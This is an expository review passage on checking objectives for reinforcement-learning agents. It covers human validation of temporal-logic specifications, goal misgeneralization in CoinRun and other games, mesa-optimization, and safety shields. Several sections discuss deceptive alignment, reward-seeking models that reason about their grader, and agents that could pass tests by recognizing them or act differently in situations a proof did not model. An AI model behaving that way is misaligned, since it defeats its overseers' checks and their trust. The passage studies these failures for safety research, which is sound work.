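Testing a duty that applies only after a violation takes some care, because an agent that usually complies will rarely trigger it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it fails, to order more medicine. In a grid-world experiment, the researchers forced an agent to make a move that violated its main duty, then checked whether the back-up duty held from there.

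The logics can contain mistakes. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2020) shows that one condition in a published theory of contrary-to-duty obligations conflicts with the others, and proposes a repair. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) examines several formalizations of a short, well-known puzzle about such duties. Only one was consistent and also represented all the puzzle's conditional sentences carefully. The paper tests consistency with a theorem prover. Formal norms can be tested this way, which is an advantage over an office handbook, whose contradictions may go unnoticed for years.

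### Can people read the result?

Even when a formula is consistent and its language is suitable, a person still has to confirm that it expresses what was intended. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence that people can do this. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. Three of these cited supporting research from the social sciences, and no paper tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

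They then ran their own experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. It used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that adds numerical comparisons and time limits. Each participant judged 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each case showed a starting map and a specification that limited the blue team's moves. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid (every plan that obeyed it would win), whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether it allowed blue to lose.

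Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would average 33%, and always answering "valid" would average 50%, because half of the cases in the pool were valid.

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they approved specifications that allowed blue to lose more often than they rejected them. Approving a bad specification is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although a single losing plan is enough to make a specification invalid. A robot's owner who checks a formula this way would approve it after imagining one good delivery.

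Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants saw specifications as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Neither did the specifications' length or nesting, though all were fairly short.

People more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher, with a correlation of about 0.28. But they were very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong, so an expert's assurance that a formula is fine is weak evidence.

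The same laboratory tried to improve people's answers by making them work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, gave 55 people a similar game with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. A control group just answered. The other participants had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification before calling it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it before calling it invalid. For some of them, software checked that each path obeyed the specification.

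Overall accuracy was 65%. The control group scored 62%, people who drew paths without feedback scored 66%, and people who drew them with feedback scored 67%, but these differences weren't significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. Accuracy rose from 45% in the earlier experiment partly because the format was easier. If we crudely assume that people either know an answer or guess at random, they knew about 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of whether a specification was valid, so the bias towards approval may depend on the set-up.

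Both experiments used a goal that is easy to formalize. Given a definition of winning, a model checker could have answered every question exactly. The game stood in for goals that are hard to write down, such as "complete the task safely", where a model checker can't provide the answers in this way. The researchers expect those goals to be harder to validate. On the other hand, most participants were new to formal methods and had a single session with an invented game, whereas office staff know their own building and would have more at stake than a few dollars.

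### Showing people the cases that matter

Both experiments required people to imagine all the runs that a formula permits. Software is good at finding such runs, so it could do that while people judge concrete cases. One participant in the study by Hurley and colleagues did something like this by hand, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for ways it could get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that tools could search for such edge cases automatically, and that lawyers or auditors, who look for loopholes professionally, might do better than logicians.

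*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called PICK. It starts with several candidate formulas, which a language model can supply, and computes examples that some candidates accept and others reject. The user accepts or rejects each example, and PICK discards a candidate after two judgments against it.

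One of their tasks was to find a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state". A tempting candidate is

eventually (red and next always (not red)),

which requires a last moment of red but permits earlier ones. The correct formula is

(not red) until (red and next always (not red)).

A run in which the light is red twice and then off forever satisfies the tempting but wrong formula and violates the correct one. By rejecting that run, someone who has never seen LTL can vote against the wrong formula without reading it.

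The researchers tested PICK with 50 people per condition. A control group chose directly from the list of candidates on problems about text-search patterns and rules about who may access which files. Judging examples significantly raised accuracy on several of the seven problems. In one text-pattern problem, accuracy was 22% in the control group, 60% among people who judged examples and could also see the candidates, and 72% among people who judged examples without seeing them. In a problem about dates where every candidate was wrong, 26% of the control group correctly rejected them all, compared with 70% and 66% of the two groups that judged examples. On the other problems the gains were smaller, and some were not statistically significant.

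For LTL, novices using PICK were right 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL got 43% and 44% of the same problems right. This is encouraging, but the trained people had to write formulas themselves, while the novices chose, indirectly, from sets that always contained the correct one. The novices' clear advantage also came from just one problem, the one about the red light. They still got 44% of the answers wrong, even though the formulas were much shorter than those in the STL experiments.

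The evidence that training helps is weaker. Krishnamurthi and Nelson, who teach formal methods, report that tools with instant feedback make the subject accessible to a broader range of students, but their evidence is classroom experience, not an experiment. Siu and colleagues review earlier research, which found that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training.

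Examples also reveal only what they display. In the LTL study, each run showed whether three coloured lights were on or off. Office staff judging runs in that format would not see the coffee stain, because no proposition covers it, but they might notice it in a video of the robot.

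## Does an agent trained on a checked objective pursue that objective?

Suppose the office staff have approved the coffee formula and the labelling function makes no mistakes. If the robot's policy is a neural network, the formula shapes it only during training. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. When training ends, the rewards and adjustments stop, although a policy trained with a reward machine still receives the machine's current state as an input. What the robot pursues then depends on the network that training produced.

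*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for the gap between the objective a system is trained on and the one it pursues. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer. A bottle cap holds water in but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching, and an ordinary image classifier likewise does no searching of its own. But training could also produce a network that does search, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. Programmers choose the objective used in training (the base objective), but nobody chooses the network's own objective (the mesa-objective), which is whatever training found that scored well in the training environment.

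Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned the second goal walks competently to the furniture. They call the problem of matching the learned objective to the written one inner alignment, which the goal check addresses. Matching the written objective to people's intentions is outer alignment, which validation addresses. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a network with some other goal has learned enough about the training objective to score highly on it as a means to its own goal.

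The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that an agent trained to get a lot of reward isn't necessarily seeking reward. Selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies it, such as reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the network need not represent reward at all. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, an essay that discusses this claim, separates the optimization that changes an agent during training from the agent's own selection of actions. An agent that stops learning at deployment only selects actions, while one that keeps learning is also still being optimized, so the feedback it receives can still correct it.

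Turner accepts that an agent could seek reward, and now thinks this is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Either possibility is a problem for someone who has checked a formula, because the robot might pursue a by-product of coffee deliveries, or it might pursue the reward signal and deliver coffee only while no easier source of reward is available.

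### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

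To test whether an agent trained to collect coins was heading for the wall at the end of a level or just going right, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. The agent also had a "critic", the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic therefore assigned high value to being near the wall, while the policy just went right, and neither matched the designers' reward for coins.

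The fault took other forms in other games. In one, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization to exclude agents that simply break down in a new environment. They compare the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of "devices", which follow fixed rules from observation to action. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and the first probability is higher. In a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-seeking agent, compared with about 0.07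 for aimless wandering. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

### Why a reward machine would not have saved it

A reward machine for CoinRun needs one working state. It gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode if "coin" is true, and otherwise gives 0. This machine would pass the internal check, and the labels in the experiment were correct.

A second machine could use "far end" in place of "coin", where "far end" means the spot beside the end wall. In every training level the two propositions become true on the same move, so the two machines give identical rewards throughout training. The training algorithm uses the rewards, not the formula, so if it starts from the same random numbers, it will produce a network with identical weights whichever machine the designer wrote. A reader or an equivalence test would find the difference between the machines immediately,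 but that difference does not affect the network.

Using the machine's structure during training doesn't help either. Counterfactual experience recalculates rewards for other machine states, but it uses the same labelled steps, and "coin" and "far end" always agree on those steps. Giving the network the current value of "coin" as an input wouldn't help much, because "coin" becomes true only when the agent touches the coin. These points don't cover an agent that reads the formula itself as it acts.

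*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce goal misgeneralization. In its example, an agent is trained to predict whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent may learn to predict correctness or to predict what a human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer.

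Explicit propositions make such ambiguities easier to find. A program could search the training logs for propositions that were always true together, and the designer could then generate levels that separate them. CoinRun would have needed few such levels, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But the search covers only listed propositions, and a designer who wants coins collected has no obvious reason to list "far end".

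### Which goals do agents learn?

Varied training doesn't always make an agent pursue the intended objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields protected it. The agent was rewarded for collecting apples but never for collecting shields. It trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data was enough to distinguish the two goals, but an agent with the wrong goal did well enough in training for the error to persist. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved correctly.

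In another of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent competently followed it and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. It kept following even though it received its own falling reward as an input.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. Brown and Young (2026) studied the problem more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some for one goal and some for two goals in succession, and tested which object each agent preferred in 276 pairings. Shape usually influenced the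 agents' choices more than colour did. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so a simple rule about which feature an agent will pick up would be unreliable.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. If a company trains a robot to deliver mail and then retrains it on a carefully checked coffee objective, the robot may still be drawn to the mail room, and checking the new objective would not reveal this. However, Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, including for kinds of training that the model had not been fitted to.

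The evidence for language models is less direct. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent given its goal in a prompt always succeeded in a grid where it had to fetch a key to open a door. Objects that looked like goals but served no purpose still systematically influenced it. The researchers suggest that associations from training, such as the one between keys and progress in games, compete with the stated goal.

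Some models also reason about whatever is scoring them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI set out to measure how far a model aims at its grader's approval instead of the behaviour its designers intended. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), cites findings that several frontier models, partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted without any special prompting. This reasoning doesn't establish the models' motive, since "what the grader wants" can be shorthand for doing the task well. But if the grader were a program that checks an LTL formula, a true reward-seeker would aim at the program's verdict, and designers would notice only where the verdict didn't match the formula's intended meaning.

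Ordinary test scores can't reveal any of this. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), every training method scored well on two tasks in levels where the intended goal and its substitute coincide, so differences could appear only in levels that separate the two. Several remedies look promising on small problems. Shah and colleagues confirmed that training on more varied levels fixes the problem in CoinRun, and *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that went for the coin after continuing to learn on the new levels without any reward information. But it is hard to know what to vary because, as Shah and colleagues point out, countless features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic.

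### What learning theory guarantees

The convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning requires the agent to try every state, which leaves little room for goal misgeneralization. But the guarantee covers only the MDP in which the agent trains. If the table records just the robot's own square and its progress, moving the coffee machine creates a different MDP, and the robot will still walk to the corner where the machine used to be, just as a neural network could. If the table also records the machine's position, convergence requires training with the machine in every position. Deep networks, which in general lack the guarantee, generalize to untried cases.

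Even in the training environment, an algorithm can't always guarantee a nearly optimal policy for an LTL objective after a reasonable number of interactions. Such a guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable, and that the number of interactions needed grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula allows this guarantee in every environment if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. "Coffee now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "eventually office" and "always not decoration" don't, so the earlier coffee formula doesn't either.

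Their proof uses a pair of environments that are easy to picture as office buildings. A robot stands in a lift with two buttons, and each press has only a small probability p of doing anything. One button takes the robot to the office and the other to a basement with no way out. The buildings are identical except that the buttons are swapped. For the task "eventually office", a robot that keeps pressing the right button succeeds with probability 1, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button succeeds with probability 0. Until the lift first moves, the robot can only guess which building it is in. The chance that it doesn't move in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ, and from this Yang and colleagues derive the requirement

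N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ at 0.1, the robot needs at least 16 presses if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The robot isn't given p, so no fixed number of presses is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this kind of problem and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

One way out is a deadline. "Reach the office within 100 moves" is learnable, and the lift shows why. If p is 0.001, even the right button succeeds only about 9.5% of the time before the deadline, so a wrong guess costs much less. Discounting works similarly. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for arriving, always pressing the right button is worth

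p / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

or about 0.01, so the wrong button is almost as good. In both cases the guarantee returns because the objective now gives little weight to rare or distant events. That may be acceptable for a slow lift. It is less acceptable for "always not decoration", since a version with a deadline of 100 moves permits the robot to break a vase on move 101.

Yang and colleagues list other ways around the problem. An engineer who knows the smallest transition probability in the building can get a guarantee for the original formula. An algorithm can also report the best ε it achieved, although that ε may be 1, which amounts to no guarantee. Other methods relax the formula by an adjustable amount and approach true LTL as that amount shrinks. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these relaxed objectives are learnable for any fixed amount of relaxation.

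It is still possible to guarantee that an agent will eventually learn an optimal policy, because such a guarantee sets no limit on how long learning takes. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, earlier LTL methods of this kind are impractical because they need too many samples and because it is unclear how to choose the settings on which their guarantees depend. The thesis develops a provably optimal method based on Q-learning that needs fewer samples.

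### Proving the behaviour instead

A defender of formal methods can accept all of this and reply that a proof about the finished policy makes its goal irrelevant, as with AlphaProof. This is the best answer to the worry. Because the proof covers every situation in the model, a deceptive agent can't pass it the way it could pass a test, by recognizing the test and behaving well for the occasion.

The behaviour check also turns any ambiguity that the designer has thought of into an ordinary bug that a checker can find. Adding the coffee machine's position to the model of the 100-square office raises the number of states from 200 (each combination of square and machine state) to 20,000. A checker would still quickly find the run in which the robot goes to the empty north-east corner. Vases are harder to check because there are 2⁹⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁹) possible layouts if each of the 98 squares without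 a coffee machine or an office may or may not hold a vase. Some tools can avoid listing every layout, but the size of the network and the world still limits what they can prove.

The learned goal matters again when the environment differs from the model. Suppose a designer had modelled CoinRun with solid end walls, as in the original game. Within that model, an agent that goes right and an agent that goes to the wall behave identically, so any proof about one holds for the other. In a level with a permeable wall, the agent that goes to the wall would stop there, while the agent that goes right would continue through it. Behaviour outside the proof's assumptions could be harmless, as with a confused robot that stands still, or worse than random, as with the agent that followed the bad guide.

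Engineers can reduce this risk by monitoring the proof's assumptions and halting the robot when one fails. For example, a robot that finds an unmapped wall can stop and call someone. Monitoring works only for assumptions that the sensors can test, and a deceptive agent could pursue a different objective if it recognized even one situation that the model left out. For a coffee robot that can stop safely, checking its behaviour and monitoring the assumptions probably makes it unnecessary in practice to check its goal. The case for skipping the goal check is much weaker for an agent that often meets new situations and can do serious harm in them.

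### Examining the agent's values

Another approach is to test the goal directly. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) tries to design a short "driver's test" that any robot could take. It defines a robot as exactly aligned if the robot's policy is optimal under the human's reward function. The test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for some reward function of its own, and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. The human's reward in state s is then w · φ(s) and the robot's is w′ · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of s.

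Under these assumptions, the tester finds the best actions in each state under the human's weights and compares them with the worse ones. Each comparison gives an inequality that the robot's weights w′ should satisfy. The tester collects the inequalities in a matrix Δ, and the robot passes if every entry of Δw′ is greater than 0. The tester doesn't need to see the weights, because asking which of two paths the robot prefers also reveals an inequality. In a grid where reaching the green goal adds 50 points, each white square subtracts 1 and each blue water square subtracts 50, it is enough to ask whether the robot prefers finishing to crossing more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares to water.

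In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues generated tests from a simulated person's preferences. The best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study, a test generated from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, exact verification is impossible, partly because a robot that chooses at random might act differently the next time.

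The CoinRun agent fits neither assumption well. If the shared features are "coin", "enemy" and "obstacle", the questions might not cover the right-hand end of the level, so a robot that also values going right could answer them all correctly. The agent also wasn't consistently rational. A tester who consulted its critic would conclude that its objective was to be at the wall, but its policy took it straight through. Rationality may still be a fair approximation for some agents. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairings.

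Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can verify approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ. This result seems to suit the goal check, and here the reward need not be a weighted sum of known features. But the robot must still be rational, and the tester must be able to build any test environment and read off the robot's entire optimal policy in it. For a neural policy that takes in camera images, doing this in even one environment would mean working through every possible image.

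## What does a shield guarantee?

A neural policy that takes in camera images is too large for anyone to determine its goal by inspecting it, and often too large to verify. A shield is a much smaller component placed between the unchanged policy and the world. It blocks or replaces any action that could lead to breaking a written rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They gave an algorithm for computing a shield from a specification and a rough model of the environment, and proved that the resulting shield works.

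The algorithm accepts only safety specifications, which are rules whose every violation happens at a definite moment. "Always not decoration" qualifies because it is violated at the step when the vase breaks, but "eventually office" doesn't, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still get there. A shield can therefore enforce the second half of the coffee formula but not the first, and a robot that never moves satisfies the half it enforces. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) points out that shields don't guarantee that an agent will learn its task. Adding a deadline turns the first half into a safety specification too, since "office within 100 moves" is violated at a definite moment.

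### Building a shield for a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, a controller decides whether the inlet valve is open or closed. The valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out of the tank. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the agent has to learn to keep that energy use low.

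The construction first translates the specification into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads each observation and action and moves to an error state if the rule is broken. For the tank, the automaton must track how long the valve has been in its current position.

A second automaton describes what the environment can do. This abstraction needs no probabilities, and for the tank it contains little more than the ranges of inflow and outflow. It must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real tank might do. It may also include things the real tank never does, so engineers can use a small abstraction for an environment they know only roughly.

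Running the two automata side by side gives a game between the environment, which picks the next observation, and the controller, which picks the next action. The controller loses if the rule is broken while the environment is behaving as the abstraction allows. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the controller wins automatically. The tank's game has 602 states. These are presumably 100 water levels times six valve histories (open or closed for one, two or at least three seconds), plus an error state and a state for when the environment has violated the abstraction.

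The algorithm then finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with every state except the error state and removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set. Each removal can make further states unsafe, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are none left to remove. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

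The tank's level, in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99. Suppose the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98. The valve must stay open for another second, and if 2 litres flow in while none flow out, the level reaches 100, so the algorithm removes this state first. It then removes the state in which the valve has been open for one second at level 96, because a second later the level could be 98. It keeps the state in which the valve is closed at level 94, since the valve can stay closed, but the shield forbids opening it there because the level could reach 96 after one second. Opening the valve can add as much as 3 × 2 = 6 litres before it can close again, so 93 is the highest level at which it may open.

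Closing the valve commits the controller to losing up to 3 litres. From level 3 that could empty the tank, so the shield doesn't let the valve close below level 4. If the valve is already closed and the level has fallen to 1, one more second could empty the tank, so the shield must open the valve. The inflow is then at least as large as the outflow, so the level can't fall further, and the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

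### The two theorems

The correctness theorem guarantees that every run the agent, the shield and the environment can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one permitted action. Both guarantees hold because each run starts in the winning region and every permitted action keeps it there. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it applies even if the policy is half-trained, random or adversarial.

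The guarantee holds only if an MDP can describe the environment, the abstraction covers everything the environment does, the labels that the shield reads are right, and the starting state is in the winning region. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres per second, the theorem no longer applies, and the game moves to a state that the controller wins automatically. Alshiekh and colleagues note that reaching this state in practice shows that the abstraction was wrong. Engineers could therefore use it as an alarm, which would provide some of the monitoring of assumptions that a behaviour proof needs anyway.

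The minimum-interference theorem limits what a shield can block. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would create a non-zero chance of a violation whatever the agent did next. The action may pose no such risk in the real environment. If the tank's inlet never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 is harmless because the level can't pass 98.5. The shield still blocks it because the abstraction allows for 2 litres per second. A cruder abstraction therefore makes the shield more restrictive, but the shield remains safe as long as the abstraction covers everything the tank can do.

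### Restricting the choice or correcting it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses one. The agent in effect faces a new MDP without the unsafe actions, so any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges, provided the agent can see the shield's state as well as its own.

A post-posed shield checks each action the agent chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. It can protect a policy that has already finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. When the shield replaces an action during training, the designer can either penalize the agent for the unsafe action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, unsafe actions may well become part of the best policy, because the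 agent isn't penalized for proposing them.

### Four experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four problems. In one, a robot in a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In another, a robot in a 15-by-9 grid also had to avoid another moving agent. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute, respectively. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions didn't reach the shielded robot's top score.

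A simulated car had to learn to drive clockwise around a block. A neural network chose its heading, and the shield's only input was which walls were within 60 pixels. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The water tank's shield took less than a second to compute. Agents found the best policy with or without it, but much sooner with it.

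The fourth problem was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded agent never broke these rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one. The agent received only the screen pixels, but the shield took the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator's internal state, so its labels were correct by construction. A robot in a real office has no simulator state to draw on, though *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes shields that work with noisy sensor readings.

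Politowicz and colleagues object that shields of this kind require too much modelling from users and too much computation in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that needing a model is their method's main drawback, but reply that if an action's safety depends on the situation, nobody can know which actions to allow without some model of the situation. That seems right, although it doesn't make the model easier to build.

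### When harm can only be made unlikely

In many environments no policy is perfectly safe. If visitors wander about an office at random, any move a robot makes might end in a collision, so a classical shield could block nearly every move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes a shield that compares risks. For each action, a model checker computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A δ-shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action available. With δ at 0.5, the robot may accept up to twice the smallest available risk, and with δ at 1, it may take only the safest actions. The shield never blocks the safest action, so the robot always has at least one action available.

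Jansen and colleagues' shield looked only ten steps ahead, partly because the probability of an accident over an unlimited future is often 1. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, after learning from observation how the ghosts tend to move. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in a large maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent still won no games because ten steps' warning was too little to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

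These are large gains, but a δ-shield doesn't guarantee a limit on total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. An example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) can easily be adapted to an office. A robot passes three places where it might break a vase. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk or a detour with none. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. The staff will accept a total risk of 20%.

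At the first place, the shortcut carries a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if the robot is careful afterwards, compared with 0.10 for the detour. With δ at 0.5, the shield permits the shortcut because half its risk, 0.095, is less than 0.10. The numbers are the same at the second place, so the shield permits that shortcut too. A robot that takes both has a risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. The second shortcut is acceptable only if the robot avoided the first, but the shield does not track whether it did.

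Adding memory doesn't fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP for which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into the left or right corridor, and each corridor has a careful route and a reckless route that is certain to break a vase. The staff accept a 50% risk. A robot that is reckless in only one corridor is within the limit, but one that is reckless in both always breaks a vase. When the robot turns reckless in the left corridor, the shield can't observe what it would have done in the right one. If the shield intervenes, it may interfere with a safe policy. If it never intervenes in either corridor, it allows the policy that always breaks a vase. Classical shields avoid this dilemma because their limit is 0, so a reckless action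 in one corridor is unacceptable whatever the robot would have done in the other.

A designer therefore has to give up either guaranteed safety or some of the safe policies. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible on the paths not taken. It permits every safe policy but can let the total risk exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths, so it keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield. A "saturated" shield is safe and cannot permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, the designer could permit recklessness on the left and forbid it on the right. Saturated shields always exist, but there is no known general algorithm for finding one. To approach one, Heck and colleagues start with a very strict shield, add choices that the agent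 has tried to make, and keep each addition only if the worst permitted policy stays within the limit.

In one test, a delivery drone trained without regard for safety had a 24% chance of an accident, above the 20% limit. A variant of the δ-shield blocked nothing. The classical shield removed the risk entirely but permitted only 21% of the drone's choices. The gradually extended shield reduced the risk to 16% and permitted 54%. Its guarantee requires complete knowledge of the MDP, including the probabilities, whereas the water tank's shield needed only ranges.

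### Shields that adapt

A fixed shield also relies on the rule and the model staying the same. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that discovers obstacles only when they come within range of its sensors. They divide the visible area into a grid. Even their coarsest grid has 400 cells, so computing a shield for every possible layout of obstacles would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ problems. Instead, they compute one shield per cell in advance, for an obstacle in that cell alone. As the robot moves, the software combines the shields for the occupied cells by keeping only the actions that all of them permit, then removes any that lead to dead ends. Computing the shields in advance took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five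 times faster than recomputing the shield from scratch.

Corsi and colleagues also had to ensure that the robot always has a safe action when it switches from one shield to the next. Their software treats everything beyond the visible area as an obstacle, and keeps using the old shield until the new one has a safe action for the robot's current position. They prove that this prevents collisions if the obstacles don't move, but this method sometimes left the robot stuck.

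Other adaptive shields learn their model of the environment. Heck and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Bethell and colleagues, in which a neural network learns to tell safe combinations of state and action from unsafe ones. They note that such methods could support provable safety if someone could formally guarantee the model's accuracy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The software estimates a range for each probability and periodically recomputes the shield as data comes in. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it.

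A cautious shield can prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would show an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it, so there is no strict guarantee during training. The shield's effect also depends on how far ahead it looks. In one test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead didn't change that rate, while one that looked 100 steps ahead reduced it to zero.

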